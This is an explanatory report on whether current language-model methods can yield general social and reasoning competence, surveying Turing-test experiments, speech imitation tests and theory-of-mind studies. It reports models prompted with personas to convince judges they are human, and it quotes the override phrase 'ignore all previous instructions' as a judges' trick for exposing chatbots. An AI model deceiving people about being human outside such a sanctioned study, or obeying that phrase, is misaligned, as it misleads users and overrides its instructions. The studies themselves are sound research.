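# Can current AI methods produce general social and reasoning competence?

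## The question and the methods it concerns

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These programs now hold conversations, write software and operate other programs. Researchers disagree about whether the methods behind them could produce a system that converses, deals with people and reasons roughly as broadly and fluently as a human adult. They also disagree about what such a system would need beyond skill at many separate tasks.

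An ordinary exchange shows what that standard involves. A friend cancels dinner an hour beforehand, writing that she has to stay late at the office. Last week she mentioned that her office would be closed that day. A good reply requires understanding language, since her message is an apology and probably also a request not to press the point. It requires memory, because without last week's remark nothing looks odd. It also requires some inference about her motives, since she may be ill, short of money, or avoiding another guest, or she may have forgotten what she said about the office. Replying "but your office is closed" would be tactless, because it amounts to calling her a liar. Timing also matters, and a short, warm answer now and a phone call on Sunday will usually do better than five worried questions tonight.

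### Narrow, general and social competence

Narrow competence is skill at one task, or one family of tasks, that a system's makers prepared it for. Chess programs have it, as do programs that only translate. General competence is adequate performance on most mental tasks an educated adult can do, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a framework by Morris and colleagues that separates depth (performance on particular tasks) from breadth (the range of tasks). A system can therefore outperform every human at a particular task and still be narrow.

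Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine with general competence, but definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this with tests that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has asked for a system that can do nearly any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both formulations, partly on the ground that human cognition is not general either, and favours definitions based on how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That objection counts against the word "general", but it has less force against the question of whether a machine can do what an adult does, because that question uses the adult only as a standard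 of comparison.

Social competence is understanding what other people know, want and feel, and acting on it well in conversation and shared activity. It has several parts, and it is possible to be good at one and poor at another. One part is pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who answers the question "Is Sarah a good colleague?" by remarking that she is always on time. The listener gathers that there is little else to praise. Another part is politeness, which concerns what linguists call face, the public self-image that each party tries to keep up. Requests, criticisms and refusals all threaten face, and the ways of reducing that threat differ between cultures. In the Persian custom of *taarof*, a ritual of offers and refusals, the right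 answer is often the opposite of the direct one.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person knows, believes, wants or feels. For example, a reader who learns that B made other plans for the evening of A and B's anniversary dinner can infer that A is hurt without feeling hurt themselves. Sensitivity to emotion is a distinct but overlapping ability. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a reply can identify a feeling correctly without conveying any warmth, or misread the situation despite sounding warm.

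The last skills that the cancelled dinner suggests are memory and timing, and work on household robots has added others. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models behave when they control such a robot, names fifteen social skills. It treats knowing when to speak and knowing what a speaker means as different abilities. In its opening example, which requires memory, someone tying their shoes by the door remarks that it is raining. If they have said on earlier mornings that they cycle to work and want a rain jacket, the robot should fetch the jacket. If they drive and need no rain gear, it should perhaps fetch nothing. The list also includes skills that a text conversation hardly involves, such as joint action (carrying a table with somebody) and repair (changing or stopping an action when the request changes). Kim and colleagues let the skills overlap for the sake of coverage,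 so the list is better read as a range of behaviour to cover than as fifteen separate faculties.

The definition includes both understanding and acting because the first doesn't guarantee the second. van Duijn and colleagues use an example from Riemer and colleagues, in which a rock-paper-scissors player correctly predicts that the opponent will play rock but plays scissors anyway. The player understands the opponent but lacks the more useful half of the competence, which is acting on that understanding.

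### How developers train a model

Current techniques start from a large neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest networks have more than a trillion weights. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how these networks process text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can encode the token's possible meanings. It then revises each vector based on the tokens before it, a step called attention. If "baseball" appeared earlier, for example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features. Finally, the network assigns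 a probability to every token that could come next.

The first training stage, pretraining, adjusts the weights so that the token which actually comes next in a very large body of text receives a high probability. In the notation of van Duijn and colleagues, training maximises

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the i-th token of the text, k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ stands for the weights. An algorithm nudges the weights in whatever direction raises L, and does so again and again over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer. The exercise sounds remote from dinner with a friend, but a great deal of text is about people. To continue "Lily missed the train. She felt very" with a likely word, a network needs to have picked up something about how people take missed trains.

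A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on human feedback. In the standard version, people compare or rate the model's outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments. The language model then produces attempts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly, and some get the preferences from a stronger model instead of from people. Much of a model's manner comes from this stage, but the feedback is a limited guide to social competence because a rater who judges a reply to the cancelled dinner sees one message and cannot see the friendship a month later.

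A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, for example by running code against tests. In one widely used method, the model produces several answers to the same problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones. Nobody has a comparable checker for tact, so the training that most directly rewards correctness affects social conduct only indirectly.

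The same procedure produces reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The steps help because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce sequences of steps that tend to end in a right answer.

### What happens when the model runs

The training methods described so far all change the model's weights. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and the other methods work by changing its input. van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a, and stress that it keeps nothing between calls. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because other software sends the earlier turns along with each new message. Examples in the prompt, or a persona prompt telling the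 model to speak as a particular kind of person, alter the model's behaviour for as long as they stay in the input. A reasoning model's intermediate steps also only lengthen the input, although the model learns to write them during training.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format, such as a search query or a few lines of Python code. The harness runs the request, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is done or the budget runs out. Developers often train models to write such requests well, which changes the weights, but making a request at run time does not change them.

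Memory works in a similar way, and its details affect how a system behaves with people. In the harness that Kim and colleagues built, a separate model reads the week's earlier dialogue before each scene and stores lasting facts, each with the day on which the robot learned it. When the controlling model searches this store, it gets back the five facts closest in meaning to its query and five more chosen with a preference for the most recent day. Such a system would detect something odd about the dinner only if the first model had stored the remark about the office and the controlling model had searched for something close enough to it. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the input reaches 70 per cent of that limit, the harness has another model rewrite the earlier turns as notes.

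Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a model's main training has ended, much as a person who misjudges one friend may handle the next one better. Developers can retrain the model's weights on new experience, and some do so with scored attempts at tasks. But van Duijn and colleagues judge that for most applications such retraining is too slow to happen during a conversation, and it can damage skills the model already had.

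### A phrase that moves

The meaning of "current techniques" has changed within a few years, and reasoning before answering is the clearest example. In 2022 it depended on the prompt alone. Wei and colleagues wrote prompts containing worked examples, and Kojima and colleagues found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" often helped even without examples. Reasoning models, which are trained to reason before answering, were new in late 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 series. In 2026 they are standard. A 2023 argument that language models cannot do something may therefore be correct about the models of its time but not apply to current ones. The strongest public models of December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares all three.

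### Three claims and the evidence for them

People who argue about machine competence are often defending different claims. The boldest is that a system with general and social competence, like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Samantha in *Her*, already exists. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, comes close to claiming this. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is strong in some areas and weak in others. How close that is to the boldest claim depends on the definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which judges claims about AGI against the definitions they invoke, finds that the well-educated-adult definition leaves open whether performance on request is enough. A system that can explain a friend's message when asked, but would never have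 noticed anything by itself, might pass or fail on that point alone.

Another claim is that the same methods would produce such a system if pushed further, which could mean more data and computing power, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or a better harness. The opposing claim is that a new method is needed, such as one that lets the weights keep learning from experience. A failure by today's models is evidence against the claim that such a system already exists, but it does not by itself decide between the other two. The line between extending current methods and adopting a new one also shifts over time. Special training in reasoning would have counted as a new method for language models in 2022 and is now ordinary practice.

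Some kinds of evidence bear on these claims more than others. Imitation experiments, in which judges try to tell a model from a person, usually last minutes and test how humanlike the model's conversation seems. They are weak evidence about reasoning. Psychological tests can isolate single abilities, but they may lack construct validity, meaning that a test may not measure the ability it is named for when the subject is a machine. For example, a model may give the right answer because the test and its solution were in the training text. Simulated households and negotiations also require the model to act on what it has understood. Unfamiliar reasoning problems test the part of the definition about tasks nobody prepared the system for. Evidence from systems in use shows whether competence carries over to real work. For example, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,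 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI.

All of that mainly concerns what exists now, though a steady trend across successive models also gives some support to the view that the same methods will go further. Training experiments give more direct evidence on whether to extend the present methods or replace them, because researchers can change one ingredient, hold the rest fixed and see which abilities appear. Arguments from principle are meant to show in advance that some ability is out of reach, and they are only as good as their account of what current methods include. Researchers' forecasts show what informed people expect, and how much weight they deserve depends on how well the same people have predicted before.

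## Imitation experiments: can judges tell a model from a person?

### Turing's game and his forecast

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange written messages with an interrogator, who must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most experimenters now use a simpler arrangement, the three-party Turing test. A judge converses with one machine and one person at the same time, both try to seem human, and the judge says which is the person.

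Turing's criterion compares two error rates. Later in the same paper he made a separate forecast, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. People have often mistaken the forecast for the criterion. In 2014 the University of Reading relied on the forecast when it announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, call this a misinterpretation, and Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, make the same distinction between the two passages. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, found that readers took model-written Reddit discussions for human ones 39 per cent of the time. They still compared that with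 a 30 per cent pass mark, which is low because a machine could meet it even if judges caught it 70 per cent of the time.

Researchers who avoid the 70 per cent figure mostly use 50 per cent, the rate at which a judge would be right by guessing. In Turing's own wording, the benchmark is the result of the man-and-woman game, so that game has to be run too. Temtsin and colleagues ran it, and 16 of their 37 interrogators (43 per cent) identified the man correctly. That isn't significantly different from half, so 50 per cent seems a fair substitute, at least for participants like theirs.

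### The San Diego experiments

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran the best-known recent tests, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in PNAS in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge held two conversations side by side, one with the human witness and one with the model, and sent the first message in each. Conversations lasted up to five minutes and messages were limited to 300 characters. Software delayed the model's replies according to the length of the messages. The judge then chose which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. After exclusions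 there were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in just over four minutes.

The experiment tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. It also included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. ELIZA served as a check, because if judges couldn't recognize even ELIZA as a machine, their failure to recognize GPT-4.5 as one would mean little.

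GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played the game with two prompts. The plain prompt contained an instruction to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that the model was human, along with the rules, recent news and facts the human participants would all know, such as the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona and these two models because these had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The results therefore show what a well-chosen set-up can achieve, and an average one would probably do worse.

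The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

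With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three games out of four. Without it, the same model lost almost two games in three and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* (2026), Bergen interprets this to mean that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how to do so. That is a limit on social competence, because a person who had to pass for a local in an unfamiliar town would have to work out for themselves how the locals talk.

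Jones and Bergen don't think the persona makes the result a cheat, because every AI system needs instructions of some kind and developers could train a model to sound human in the same way. They also point out that superficial tricks might explain why a model loses but can't fully explain why it wins, because to win it has to seem more human than the actual person in the other window. That person had no coaching, however, and they wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a slangy, introverted nineteen-year-old.

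The 73 per cent figure is also odd because a perfect imitation of the average participant would win half the time. Judges who pick the machine as the human more often than that are responding to some difference between it and the people, but drawing the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI. If they are right, the results should shift as people's ideas about AI change, even if the models stay the same.

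Five minutes is short, so the researchers ran a third experiment with fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona. In 396 games among 205 Prolific workers, the median conversation had 22 messages. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. LLaMa's rate was nine points lower than among Prolific workers in the five-minute games, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. The extra ten minutes did not let judges identify the human reliably. The replication left out undergraduates, though, who had been harder to fool.

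### What the judges asked

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In San Diego, only 12 per cent of games contained questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and in 50 per cent they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent they simply asked whether the witness was human. (A game could fall under several headings.)

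Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least successful ways to identify a language model, probably because people have written so much about experiences such as falling in love that a model has plenty to imitate. Judges did better when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for derailing chatbots, such as "ignore all previous instructions". However, few judges tried these methods, and those who did may have been more skilful in general.

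The reasons judges gave for their verdicts were also mostly about manner. Linguistic style came up in 27 per cent of them and conversational flow in 23 per cent, and many judges reported only a gut feeling. More accurate verdicts tended to rest on how directly a witness handled questions, or on something the witness did not know. One judge noted that a witness had missed something "any AI should know". Similar reasoning misled some judges into taking ELIZA for a person, because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

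This makes the game a weak test of reasoning. Judges rarely ask questions that require it, and a model that answers a hard question instantly and correctly may give itself away, so it has to hide much of what it can do to win. The San Diego results are good evidence that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could keep up a conversation as a plausible stranger, for five minutes in one case and fifteen in the other, but they don't show whether either model could plan a week's work or follow a difficult argument. Some philosophers object to any test based on behaviour, because even a gigantic look-up table of stored replies could pass.

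### A stricter test with the opposite result

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result with GPT-4-Turbo. In 36 of their 37 games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, the interrogator identified the machine. The interrogator and the human contestant sat in separate rooms. The team excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments from these games because Turing had said that interrogators should not be experts on machines. There was no time limit, and the games against the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average.

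In the researchers' own data, the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. This gives little support to their view that the five-minute limit in earlier tests cut judges off before they had examined the contestants properly. Models with a persona also still passed in the fifteen-minute games in San Diego, which lasted about as long as the average game at Canterbury.

The choice of model and the instructions it received look like better explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was older than any of the OpenAI models that Jones and Bergen tested, and even the newer GPT-4o, on a plain prompt, won only 21 per cent of its games. The Canterbury team told the model to play a student at the university with a unisex name, but also to use formal language, keep answers to two sentences at most, ask few questions in return, make frequent grammatical errors and leave out punctuation. Students rarely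 chat in formal prose full of mistakes, and the San Diego judges had paid more attention to style than to anything else. The Canterbury prompt also included an instruction to pause before answering, as if to think and type, but only the software running the model can add such a pause, as it did in San Diego. Neither team tried the other's prompt, so how much each factor contributed is still unknown.

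Both results can be correct, since one comes from an older model with instructions that probably hurt its performance and the other from newer models with instructions chosen because they worked. Together they suggest that the claim "language models pass the Turing test" can't be judged true or false without specifying the model, the prompt and the judges.

### The Finnish test, and what a "pass" means

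English may also have given the models an advantage, since so much of their training text is in English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, therefore ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. Far less text exists in Finnish, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Finns are also heavy users of AI, which should make them better at recognising its prose. In earlier imitation games with human players, even second-generation Somalis raised in Finland had struggled to pass as majority Finns. The researchers predicted that judges would identify the model, ChatGPT 5.2, more often than chance.

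The games ran online with no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Each of the 36 participants who finished was a judge in one game while answering as the human in another. Judges asked at least three questions, saw both answers at once, and recorded a verdict after each pair of answers and a final verdict at the end. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the researchers' criterion because the judges did no better than chance.

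How much does 17 out of 36 show? The share of right verdicts is 0.47. Statisticians express the uncertainty in such a figure as a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. The simplest formula for it is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of verdicts. With p = 0.47 and n = 36, the square root comes to 0.083 and the margin to 0.16. The interval therefore runs from about 31 to 64 per cent. (Wilson's formula, which behaves better in small samples, gives 32 to 63.) Leaving out the undecided verdicts makes it 17 out of 33, or 52 per cent, with an interval from 34 to 69. So the result fits judges who are merely guessing. It also fits judges who pick out the human six times in ten.

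A pass of this kind means that the experiment failed to find a difference, and the fewer judges an experiment has, the more likely it is to miss a real one. With 36 right-or-wrong verdicts, judges would need at least 25 right answers to beat chance at the usual 5 per cent level. If Finns in general could identify the human 60 per cent of the time, an experiment of this size would reach 25 right answers only about once in six tries, and the model would "pass" the other five times.

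Larger samples are one remedy. It takes about 96 verdicts to narrow the interval to ten points either side, and about 384 to narrow it to five. Another remedy is to include a machine that ought to fail, which is why the San Diego experiment included ELIZA. A result that clearly favours the machine is also more informative than a draw. GPT-4.5 with its persona won 185 of 254 games, which gives an interval of roughly 67 to 78 per cent, well above 50.

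There is some evidence that the Finnish judges were not guessing at random. Segersven and Henttonen sorted all 178 verdicts that judges gave after single questions by the kind of cue the judges used, and scored each kind from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Verdicts based on language scored lowest, at −0.35, yet half of the judges began with language. Judges took colloquial Finnish, typing errors and loose grammar as signs of a person, but the model produced them too. One judge asked what each respondent would tell their ten-year-old self, then decided based on a missing comma and a colloquial word form. Verdicts based on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14. Those based on the known habits of language models scored 0.29, though the last result fell just short of statistical significance.

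The Finnish test also bears on the objection to personas. Instead of writing a character for the model themselves, the researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that human participants received and asked it to write a prompt that would help a language model take part convincingly. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. In San Diego, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had needed people to tell them how to seem human. The newer model seems to have worked out much of this by itself, although 36 games are weak evidence. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven ran with another colleague, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

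### Differences that human judges miss

Automatic methods can detect a model even when it fools people. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic judges could identify the human witness in each of 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego games. The original human judges had been right in 55 per cent of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that analyses statistical patterns in text, was right in 89 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 76 per cent.

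The persona fooled the language models too, though less often than it fooled people. Without a persona, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96 per cent of the time and the human judges 69 per cent. With one, those figures fell to 59 and 40. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, presumably because a persona alters what a model writes about more than it alters the statistics of its word choice. However, GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that some of the newer models' success may also come from training on the older models' output.

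AI judges do not always do this well. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. Guessing between a person and a machine would have identified far more, which suggests that those judges took nearly everyone for human. That tendency could not lower a judge's accuracy in the benchmark built from the San Diego games, because exactly one witness in each pair was a machine and the judge had to choose between them.

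Statistical traces in word choice that only software can find matter little to the question of general competence, because a friend reading a message has no use for them. They do show that whether a model is "indistinguishable" from a person always depends on the kind of judge.

The most extensive comparison so far, *Turing-like tests for language and vision* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three involved language (conversation, captioning pictures and associating words) and three involved vision (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people look). Then 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges worked through 72,191 tests. The researchers concluded that AI systems are getting closer to people on such tests, but did not conclude that the systems pass them.

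### Groups and friends

Most conversation is less like an interrogation than these games, and some researchers have loosened the format. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and models together in chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Nobody knew how many of the others were human, and afterwards everyone, including the models, had to say who was. People sometimes mistook models for humans, though the experiment involved only 17 people and 19 models. In the Reddit experiment, Bouleimen and colleagues had participants read a human discussion and a model-written one side by side. Participants identified the human discussion 66 per cent of the time when the other was written by GPT-4o, but only 56 per cent when it was written by Llama 3 70B, even though the prompt gave the models no personas. The most accurate readers pointed to the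 model-written threads' formality and lack of sarcasm and humour. Because readers could not ask questions, the experiment tests whether the writing looks right and gives little evidence of how a model copes with an unexpected reply.

Apart from those with groups, almost all these experiments involve strangers, who have no shared past to keep straight. The friend who cancels dinner because of a closed office, however, is writing to someone who remembers what she said last week. Wellyanto and colleagues study this kind of relationship in their Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with two participants, one the judge knows and another pretending to be that person.

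The team first played the game with ten groups of three people who knew one another. They then built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors. It searches ten years of the author's private messages for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. It also uses the cues that people in the first study had relied on to recognise each other, such as vocabulary, personality and facts about a person's life. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues served as judges. When the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20.

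Neither result can be distinguished from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues say. The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval is 40 to 89 per cent for the 7 out of 10, and 43 to 82 per cent for the 13 out of 20. If a larger study found the same two percentages, they would mean that the imitator was more convincing than most friends would be, but less convincing than the real person.

The rules also protect the impersonator. Rounds last at most ten minutes, and participants must discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. In the games among people, the organisers threatened to disqualify anyone who asked unrelated personal questions, since "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would end the game at once. But such questions would reveal whether the participants share a past. The team also describes an independent experiment, the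 Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person was to have written them. The systems did far better with strangers than with people who knew the person. So far, the evidence for convincing imitation is strongest when the judge knows little about the person being imitated.

### Speech

Written tests also leave out the voice. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which take in spoken audio and answer aloud, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Twenty-eight volunteers from ten countries and regions recorded conversations with these systems in a studio, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. To keep the systems from announcing that they were assistants, the researchers had volunteers open with an opinion or gave the system a role, such as the speaker's mother. They discarded recordings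 in which a system revealed that it was a machine. By mid-September 2025, 397 people had listened to recordings on a game website and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human.

No system came close to passing. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people speaking English and 70 per cent for real people speaking Chinese. The listeners couldn't ask questions, which should have made it easier for the systems to pass.

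The systems' main problem was their delivery, not their words. When people rated the recordings on 18 qualities, the systems scored close to humans on logical coherence and on remembering what had come earlier in these short exchanges. But their rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they stressed the wrong words or stressed the right ones too weakly. They seldom hedged, said "um" or audibly took a breath, and their emotional expression and conversational character also seemed artificial. Even a spoken "yeah, probably" needs a pitch, a speed and a degree of enthusiasm, any of which can be wrong and none of which is present in typed text.

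An artificial-sounding voice explains only part of the failure. The researchers also used text-to-speech programs to voice written scripts, some of which were lightly edited transcripts of real conversations. Listeners judged these dialogues to be human less often than real conversations, but more often than dialogues with most of the nine systems. Since the scripted voices were synthetic too, the way the systems respond to a live partner must also make them less convincing.

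Of these listeners, those most familiar with AI were right 79 per cent of the time and those least familiar 64 per cent, whereas knowledge of language models made no consistent difference in San Diego. Perhaps listeners learn with experience to recognise a synthetic voice, while text gives experienced readers fewer clues.

Live speech adds the problem of timing. In ordinary conversation, the gap between turns is often only about a fifth of a second. Planning and starting even a short sentence takes longer than that, so listeners have to predict where the speaker will stop and prepare a reply while still listening. People also murmur agreement, talk over each other and interrupt. Many voice systems instead wait for a silence before they answer. A system that treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn will reply late when the speaker has finished, and will interrupt when the speaker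 has stopped to think. Shortening the wait makes replies quicker but causes more interruptions.

Full-duplex speech systems are meant to solve this by listening and talking at the same time, as people do. Such a system can stop talking when the other person interrupts, or say "mm-hm" without taking over the conversation. It still has to learn when to do these things, which depends on what the other person is saying and how they feel about it. This timing is therefore part of social competence, and text-only tests cannot measure it.

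Li and colleagues removed most of the timing cues from their experiment by evening out the pauses in the recordings and dropping many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, because many of the systems could not interrupt. The nine systems failed even with that help, and they would presumably have been easier to spot in a live conversation. They all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how convincing a voice system from late 2026 would be.

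### Hours of questioning: the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The best-known proposal for a harder text test comes from a 2002 bet between Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet against him. *Bet 1* in the Long Now Foundation's register of long-term bets lists the stakes as $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

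*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules to prevent later disputes between the two men. In each trial, three judges interview four candidates, the computer and three people, by text alone. Each judge interviews each candidate for two hours, so the computer faces six hours of questioning per trial. A session consists of at least three trials. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the three people.

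In two hours, a judge could do things the San Diego judges had little time for, such as returning to a story the candidate told an hour earlier, explaining the rules of an invented game and then playing it, or working through a problem together and watching how the candidate handles its own mistakes. This would test reasoning and memory more thoroughly than five minutes of small talk. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more. They also propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology as judges, paying judges for accuracy, and letting them practise with feedback.

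Kurzweil has been slow to claim victory. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims that a computer had passed. The bet was still open in October 2025. At that time, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that an AI would pass this version of the test before 2030 at 85 per cent, on Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* Traders on Manifold gave about 60 per cent in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only if the foundation formally declares Kurzweil the winner. That would require someone to organise the interviews as well as build the machine.

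## Psychological tests for people, given to models

Since 2023, researchers have given language models many psychological tests that try to isolate a single ability, whereas a judge in an imitation game forms one overall impression of a witness. Tests of theory of mind have caused the most argument, because models soon gave the right answers but often got them wrong after small changes to the stories.

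### The popcorn bag

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task to find out when children begin to understand that other people can be mistaken. Researchers often give language models a later version, which is roughly as follows. Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, but she reads the label. What does she believe is in the bag?

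The right answer is chocolate. The test-taker knows that the bag holds popcorn and has to set that knowledge aside to answer from Sam's point of view. Children usually learn to do this between the ages of four and six.

Now suppose that the bag is transparent and everything else stays the same. Sam can see the popcorn, so the label no longer misleads her, and the right answer is popcorn. Most adults would find this obvious. In another version, a friend whom Sam trusts tells her beforehand that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) explains that the answer is again popcorn, because the friend is more credible than the label. Models that get this wrong have followed the most recent or conspicuous cue and failed to account for what Sam had already learned.

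### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

Michal Kosinski started the argument by suggesting that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of training on text. To keep the models from relying on memorized answers, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many of them as a six-year-old. A table in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) gives a similar age for GPT-4 but places the older GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old. GPT-4 is presumably not worse than GPT-3.5, so these ages probably depend a good deal on the version of the test and how strictly the researchers scored it.

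Tomer Ullman replied in February 2023 by testing GPT-3.5 on altered versions of the stories, including the one with the transparent bag. GPT-3.5 passed the original stories but often answered the altered ones as if nothing had changed. Ullman concluded that what these models had was "probably not Theory-of-Mind".

In 2024 Strachan and colleagues compared models and people more broadly, using five kinds of theory-of-mind test. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and was better at understanding irony and other non-literal remarks. Critics objected that the tests came from published research, which GPT-4 had probably seen in training. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by writing new questions, called ToMBench. People got about 85 per cent of them right and GPT-4 about 75 per cent.

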